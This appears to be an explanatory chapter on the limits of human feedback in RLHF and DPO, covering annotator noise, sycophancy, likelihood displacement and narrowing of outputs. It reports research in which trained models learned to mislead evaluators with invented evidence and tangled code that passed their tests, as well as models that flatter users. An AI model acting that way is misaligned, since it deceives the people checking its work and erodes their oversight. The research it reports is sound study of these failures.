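For ratings, the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving the error takes four times as many raters. In a small example from *UltraFeedback* (2023), three students each judged 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 matched individual students 59.7% of the time on average and the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts were the same in both calculations, so agreement rose because the majority was a steadier standard than a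 single student.

Developers can benefit from averaging even without several labels for every pair, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. Random slips then weaken the reward without reversing it. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the 14-day answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators accidentally click the answer they didn't prefer one time in ten, 82% of the recorded choices will favor the 14-day answer and the fitted gap will be 1.5. The policy will then move less for the same KL penalty. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time, about as well as one annotator predicts another, and the choices of other annotators 69.6% of the time.

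Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistency can do harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent annotators also tend to be lenient, averaging their ratings with everyone else's will not remove the leniency. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, though, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper also leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

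### When people want different things

Imagine that the shop's assistant now always states the terms correctly, and the developers want to choose between three styles of answer. The short answer gives the terms in one sentence. The full answer adds a clear paragraph about faulty items, and the rambling answer covers the same ground badly. Of the shop's customers, 60% have simply changed their minds about a purchase. They like the short answer best, then the full one, then the rambling one. The other 40% have a faulty item. They like the full answer best, then the rambling one, and the short one least. Nobody makes a mistake, and the comparisons come out like this:

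| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against full | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developers compare only the short and full answers, the reward model will score the short one 0.4 higher. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards will be 0.3 higher for the full answer than for the short one. Those rewards predict that 58% of customers would choose the full answer over the short one, but only 40% do. No set of three rewards can reproduce all the percentages in the table.

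Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved in general that, given unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up, a standard reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins, shown in the last column of the table. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In this example, the hidden context is whether the customer's item is faulty. In other cases, it can be the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

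Under the Borda count, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data, as it did when the rambling answer was added. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% said they preferred the rambling answer to the full one, the full answer's average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win.

A comparison also doesn't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may leave a poorer student without the information they need to afford college. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, but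 most users prefer answers that leave it out. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, which is roughly what happens with slips and passing moods.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

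$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 between the means, the predicted share is 92% if both spreads are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. The model can learn the spread because a divisive answer leaves a recognisable pattern. The shop's short answer wins 60% of the time against a good competitor and also 60% of the time against a bad one. An answer that everyone found mediocre would lose to the good one and beat the bad one.

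The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model received no label showing which half a comparison came from. The method detected the mixture, as the answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores in a model trained on both halves, compared with 89% in a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 77% in one trained only on the harmlessness half.

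The team then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time, but only 13% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range. With this cautious scoring, it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The team did not train a chatbot on these reward models. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people disagree, but they can't use it to decide whose preferences to follow.

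Some apparent conflicts between annotators come from ambiguous instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem. Developers who mistake this for a clash of values may build personalised models when they only needed to rewrite the question.

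### Do raters prefer answers that agree with them?

Suppose annotators overrate a certain kind of answer by an average of $b$ points, and individual ratings scatter around that inflated average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the mean of $n$ ratings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging more ratings reduces the error from random scatter but not the error from a bias that annotators share. If annotators add half a point to flattering answers and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected squared error is 1.25 with one annotator and 0.26 with a hundred, and adding more annotators cannot bring it below 0.25.

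*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people favour answers that match the user's views, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose an answer if it was more truthful.

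The same team tested the bias more directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers saw one answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and another that endorsed it. The researchers had used a reward model to pick an unusually persuasive endorsement from 4,096 attempts. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up. They also weren't the people who supposedly held the false belief, so flattery can't explain their errors. Sharma and colleagues suggest that combining more people's votes could help. Majority voting would improve the results on misconceptions where most people already prefer the correction, but worsen them where most people prefer the endorsement.

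Clear instructions may reduce the bias. NVIDIA told its annotators to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 1.4% of their written justifications mentioned factors related to sycophancy and 5.9% mentioned style. But this is weak evidence, since annotators who prefer a response because it agrees with them are unlikely to give that as the reason.

The best counter-evidence is recent. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement that the user's claim deserved from agreement that it didn't. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. In two checks, its grades matched human judgements about 92% and 93% of the time. The researchers examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models'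 answers, and Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
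| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, is thus a preference for agreeing with people who are right, which weakens the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. Chatbot Arena voters, however, often favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the projects gave people different tasks, since visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they personally like. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

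One possible precaution is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. Lambert credits the question of whether to do this to the researcher John Schulman. A conversation can't easily continue while a stranger chooses between the replies, and products that learn from their own users can't take this precaution at all. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. A later section covers a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

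### Confidence hides mistakes

A false claim, such as an invented refund rule, sounds more believable when an assistant states it firmly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant. Crowd workers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

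| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked no more than about 60 answers under each instruction, and they knew what they were testing, so the exact percentages are uncertain. These limitations less easily explain the opposite trends in the two columns.

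Crowd workers made mistakes about facts even though the instructions asked them to check Wikipedia or Google. Nothing ensured that they did so for a claim that already sounded right. First impressions also seem to have mattered. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer to a different question, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

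In a separate experiment, different workers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. An annotator might therefore notice an invented rule and still give the answer a high score. Separate questions about accuracy, like those on InstructGPT's rating form, avoid this problem, but the table shows that the responses can also be badly wrong.

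Expertise clearly helped here, since the researchers found several times as many errors as the crowd workers did. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA hired specialists with relevant degrees for science questions and with work experience for code, and encouraged them to search the web. Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two public tests. But the project changed the questions, the annotators and the filtering together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from expertise. The specialists' kappa on science questions was 0.894, almost the same as the 0.896 for general questions.

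### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

So far the answers have stayed fixed, but in training the model changes in response to the judgements. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong. Half of these are clumsy and fool 20% of annotators, and the other half quote a made-up clause of the shop's terms and fool 80%. If training removes most of the clumsy mistakes, the assistant will be more accurate, but the mistakes that remain will be mostly the kind people miss. If training instead turns the clumsy mistakes into convincing ones, accuracy won't improve.

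Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

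The reading model was trained with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on the judgements of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
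|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators' error rate ended up above 50%, worse than chance. Evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained. Readers still used the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

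The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code so tangled that evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. The models learned these behaviours without being asked to. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

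The first row of the table shows that the problem occurred even with untimed judgements in the training data, so giving evaluators more time may not be enough to prevent it, although people working without a time limit did supply the correct answers to the reading questions. During training, the policy's outputs were scored by a reward model that imitated these careful judges, not by the judges themselves. A later section covers the errors that reward models add. The experiment is also more than two years old, and its models were small even then, so it shows that ordinary training can have this effect but not how large the effect is in current systems.

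### Can other models help raters?

An AI assistant can help evaluators find errors. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that comments on code to help people find bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject a correct program. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

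Wen and colleagues list other forms of help, including models that split a task into smaller parts, write test cases or debate each other in front of a human judge. They complain that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind their own training produced. Good results on other errors may not carry over to these. For example, a detector that uses a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the programs from their experiment.

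Annotators who follow a language model's advice can also end up recording its preferences instead of their own, and NVIDIA banned its annotators from using language models at all. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a language model's choices between an answer that drew on the user's personal history and one that didn't. The model picked the personalised answer much more often than users did, and matched their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

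Help for annotators is safer when they can check it. For example, the shop's annotator can read the written terms to check a critic's claim that they contain no 60-day rule, but has only the critic's opinion to go on when the claim is that an answer is too impersonal.

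## What does judging one output change about the others the same input could produce?

An annotator who rejects the 60-day refund has seen it once, and would give the same verdict whether the assistant invents that rule in one answer out of ten or one out of a million. Training on the verdict still changes the probability of every answer the assistant could give to that question, and to many other questions. The central limit of human feedback on a model whose outputs vary is that people judge only samples, so customers can receive answers that nobody has judged.

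Chance also affects what a model can learn from a comparison. Suppose an annotator compares two random answers from the assistant, which is right 90% of the time. Both answers will state the real terms in 81% of pairs, and both will invent a rule in 1%. Only the remaining 18% of pairs will contain one of each. In most of the other pairs, both answers are correct, so the annotator's choice can only reflect something like tone or length.

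### How a verdict spreads

An exact wording almost never comes up twice. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. A model that stored a separate probability for every wording would gain almost nothing from a verdict on one of them. But a language model computes all its answers with the same parameters, so an adjustment for one answer also moves others. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on an answer $y$ with advantage $A$, the effect on another answer $y'$, possibly to a different question $x'$, is approximately

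$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The dot product of two answers' gradients is positive when adjusting the model to make one answer likelier also makes the other likelier. This is probably true of an answer that promises "a full refund within 60 days" and one that promises "your money back for two months", so penalizing the first also makes the second less likely. The same update may also reduce invented rules about gift cards or delivery times. InstructGPT could not have improved on requests from new customers if feedback on one answer had affected only that answer.

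This spread can also make correct answers less likely. Suppose the shop's terms do allow a full refund for faulty items. The annotator rejected the 60-day answer without marking which part was wrong, so the update makes the whole answer less likely, including its polite opening and the words "full refund". The polite opening also appears in accepted answers, so the updates to it roughly cancel. But if "full refund" appears almost only in rejected answers, the assistant may learn to avoid the phrase and start refusing refunds to customers with faulty items. To prevent this, the developers need comparisons in which a full refund is the right answer.

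### What the best possible policy leaves behind

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, derived earlier, has a simple form for two kinds of answer. If the real terms score $\Delta$ higher than the invented rule, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{invented})}{\pi^*(\text{real})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{invented})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{real})}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

The reference model's odds are 10 to 90. With a reward gap of 2, which corresponds to 88% of annotators preferring the real terms, the formula gives:

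| β | Share of invented answers | Out of 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback training | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 |

A smaller $\beta$ reduces the share further, but never to zero, because $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ is positive for any finite gap. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace this to the slope of the KL penalty. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the slope steepens without limit, while the benefit of removing each unit of probability stays fixed. Past some point, removing more probability would increase the penalty by more than the benefit.

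These percentages assume that training reaches the exact optimum, that the rewards are correct, and that all invented answers score equally badly. The last two matter a great deal. Suppose one tenth of the invented answers quote a made-up clause so convincingly that the reward model scores them as highly as the real terms. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the unconvincing inventions fall from 9% of all answers to about 0.2%, but the convincing ones rise slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would leave that 1.1% unchanged, because the policy can only move away from answers that the reward model scores lower.

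Real training also usually stops short of the optimum. The formula treats every question separately, but in practice an update for one question changes the answers to others. The true share of invented answers could be higher or lower than the share in the table, so developers have to measure it.

### Why rare failures get little correction

The formula would cut the odds of a rare failure by the same factor as those of a common one. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers would fall to about one in 7,400 with a gap of 2 and a $\beta$ of 1. But training reaches that point much more slowly. Take a simple model with one adjustable score for each kind of answer. The average push that the policy gradient gives to the score of kind $i$ is

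$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of that kind of answer, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and failures earn 0, a failure with a probability of 10% gets an average push of −0.09. A failure with a probability of 0.1% gets about −0.001, which is 90 times weaker.

This small average consists of occasional strong corrections separated by long stretches with none. If the policy writes eight answers to a question, a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears among them about 0.8% of the time ($1 - 0.999^8$). In GRPO, the other 99.2% of groups contribute nothing if all their answers earn the same reward. When the failure appears once among the eight, its advantage is −2.6, which is a large correction. But training may end before that happens for a given question.

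Feedback is more likely to reduce a rare failure if the failure has the same cause on many questions. Eight answers to each of 1,000 questions about returns would contain about eight failures, and correcting those could reduce the rest because the model uses the same parameters for every question. This doesn't help with a failure specific to one question.

Developers could draw more samples, but they would need about 700 answers to a particular question for an even chance of seeing the failure at least once. Paying annotators to read that many answers to every question would be too expensive. A reward model could score them for less money, but it may well give the failure a high score if its training comparisons never included one of that kind.

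Developers can find failures more efficiently by looking for them deliberately. They can write questions likely to make the assistant invent rules, or use another model to flag suspicious answers, and send the resulting answers to annotators. A failure that makes up 0.1% of ordinary answers might then appear in half of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this overrepresentation doesn't distort the fitted reward gap, because the model only predicts which answer wins within each pair. The search will still miss failures that nobody thought to look for, and a failure provoked by a strange question may have a different cause from one that an ordinary customer encounters.

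### Fresh samples and coverage

Another option is to keep collecting judgements on the policy's latest answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed why this helps. Their analysis centres on coverage, which is how well a model's sampled answers represent those the best policy would give. They express it as a number $C$, which is large when the starting model rarely gives such answers.

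Suppose developers collect all their comparisons from the starting model and want to bring the error in the learned policy down to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case they need about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. If they instead collect a new batch after each round of DPO, they need about the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{and}\quad C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

where $R$ limits how far the best policy can lie from the starting model. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, that is 100,000 comparisons from the starting model or about 5,000 collected in rounds. The first batch improves the policy a little, the better policy samples more useful answers, and comparisons of those answers teach it more.

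Both approaches still need at least about $C$ comparisons to get started. If the starting model almost never produces a good answer to some question, neither approach can learn that answer from only a few comparisons, because annotators rarely see it. The proof also assumes a much simpler kind of policy than a neural network, and feedback that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Kim and colleagues then tested the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the starting model won 32.0% of comparisons after a correction for length. Three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds with fresh samples gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in turn. The model trained on the fixed dataset scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with 57.2% against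 55.5%. A reward model supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows the benefit of fresh samples when labels are cheap and consistent.

Fresh samples expose faults that become common during training, but a rare failure is just as rare in the new batch, or rarer if training has begun to reduce it. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of questions and answers, chosen to include enough of each kind of answer to estimate that kind's reward well. In their simplified setting, two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage is. The method needs a description of all the relevant ways answers can differ, which nobody has for a customer-support assistant, but the principle supports adding failures found by deliberate search to ordinary samples.

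### When DPO lowers the preferred answer too

DPO often makes the preferred answer in a comparison less likely, although the comparison seems to imply that it should become more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it is the same whether the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, or they fall by 5 and 15. In the second case, the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely, and the probability removed from both answers goes to answers that no annotator compared.

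*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports measurements from a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH data. The log-likelihood of preferred answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely continuation rose by 5.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this would count as progress under the DPO formula, because the predicted preference for the chosen answer would rise from 50% to 81%.

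The cause lies in the shared parameters. If the model had one adjustable score per answer, DPO would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and the preferred answer would always gain. But a language model computes a token's score as the dot product of two vectors, one that belongs to the token and one that summarises the text so far. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed the simplest case, in which each answer is a single token. A DPO step changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to

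$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big)$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. Here $W_z$ is the vector of token $z$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected tokens. If the two have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common.

Suppose developers train a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and each word has two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how common it is as a one-word reply: (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 2) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so they differ only in how common they are. A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" twice as much as that of "No". If the model starts at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", and the score of "No" rises by 3, the loss falls because "Never" almost vanishes, but the model now answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No"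 30%.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers and repeated the experiment with ten different prompts:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Average fall in the preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 85% → 1% | Mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" to "Never" | 65% → 44% | "Yes" and "Yeah", as well as other forms of "No" |
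| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" to "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. The researchers call such shifts likelihood displacement, which is a problem only when the answers that gain probability are worse than the preferred one.

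Longer answers add another effect, which Ren and Sutherland named squeezing. Once two answers diverge, they no longer share a context, so DPO only pushes down the rejected answer's tokens at later positions. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and training pushes down the third. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. The most likely token gained all the probability that the other two lost, even though nobody rejected the second token.

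### A safety experiment that backfired

*Unintentional Unalignment* reports that DPO training intended to make two models refuse more dangerous requests made them refuse fewer. The models already refused most such requests before training. Each wrote two answers to every prompt, and refusals counted as better than compliance. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts, so most of the training data compared one refusal with another, much like "No" with "Never". The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on prompts outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that preferred answers lost probability on test data.

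The answers in this experiment came from the models themselves, so sampling from the policy is not a safeguard on its own. It even makes similar pairs more common, because a model that usually refuses will usually refuse twice. But on-policy training does give developers a chance to notice the problem. If they sample again after a short round of DPO, compliant answers will appear in the new batch and can be ranked below refusals.

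Similar pairs are also the easiest to remove. Razin and colleagues add up the summary vectors at every position of each answer, giving $H_w$ for the preferred answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is higher when the answers in a pair are more similar. In general preference data, training on the groups of pairs with the highest scores caused the largest falls in the probability of the preferred answers, while training on those with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of words that differed between the answers did not predict this. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

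Developers can also add an imitation term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely. In the safety experiment, the term kept refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a model trained with such a term. The implicit reward of preferred answers stayed within 0.1 of zero, while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2. There was no comparison run without the term, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from it.

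Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty. They proved that DPO's loss is the same whether this penalty covers every possible answer or only those in the dataset. If it covers only those in the dataset, and some other answer has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts each answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its original probability. Their replacement removes this incentive and performed about as well as DPO on their tests.

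DPO has made many models better at following instructions despite displacement, probably because most requests have many good answers and the lost probability often goes to one of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to worsen mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. The shop's assistant faces a similar risk when it states the terms. Pairs that set the real terms against an invented rule are relatively safe, but in the opening calculation, 81% of random pairs contained two correct answers. Training on those pairs to improve tone could move probability to answers that give the wrong number of days.

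### How feedback narrows the outputs

Feedback training can also make a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues tested this in 2024. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that, in their tests, PPO reduced variety in summaries, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. Researchers have since looked for the causes, several of which follow from the formulas above.

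A small $\beta$ turns a modest majority preference into a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer. In the previous section, 60% of the shop's customers preferred the short answer to the full one, which gave a reward gap of 0.4. If the reference model gives the two equally often, the best policy gives the short answer 60% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At the usual setting of 0.1, the 40% of customers with a faulty item would hardly ever see the answer they prefer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) argues that the objective itself causes this kind of narrowing, whatever algorithm the developers use. It proposes rescaling the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all the high-scoring answers.

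Training can also widen the gap in probability between equally good answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, a wrong one has 20%, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8, so the formula for the average push gives 0.10 for the first answer's score and 0.06 for the second's, which increases the first answer's lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that, in general, maximising average reward causes this collapse toward one answer, and that too little exploration is an incomplete explanation.

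Annotators may add to the problem by preferring text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The reference model stands in for what people find familiar, since it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

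$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, raising their probabilities to a power $\gamma$ above 1 favours whichever was already the most common. Three such answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 66%, 24% and 11% if $\gamma$ is 2, and at 92%, 7% and 1% if $\gamma$ is 5. Among these answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5 or 0.2, except that training has built the change into the model.

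To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset in which annotators had rated both answers equally correct. The answer that a base model (one with no feedback training) found more predictable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But equally correct answers may still differ in quality, and predictable text is often clearer, so part of the measured effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. The estimates are also based on the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, which uses whole answers.

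Nor is all of the narrowing due to feedback. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

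| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, which left DPO little to remove. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct version, whose examples came from more sources. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning stayed varied but solved only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

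### When narrowing is a loss

Less variety is good when the answers that disappear are wrong. To see how often this was the case, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing incorrect programs. On mathematics, 57–64% remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, 83% remained, so the model was mostly losing different ways to comply.

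The clearest loss of variety was in fiction. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, and training reduced this to about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A judge that reads one story from each model can't tell that the next one would be much the same, so ordinary comparisons don't reward a model for preserving variety.

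Narrowing also does harm when the most common answer is wrong. Developers sometimes sample several answers and take the most frequent one. Doing this on TruthfulQA made every model in the study less accurate, because their answers had converged on the misconceptions the questions were designed to test.

Whether a model's outputs vary too little depends on what they are supposed to represent. Skobelev and colleagues divide the chance that two of a model's answers to a prompt match by the chance that two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had a median ratio between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning, so their answers matched too often. On programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity between programs, some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level of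 variety, whether they started above or below it. But this requires data with the right spread of answers, which a set of winning answers from comparisons doesn't provide.

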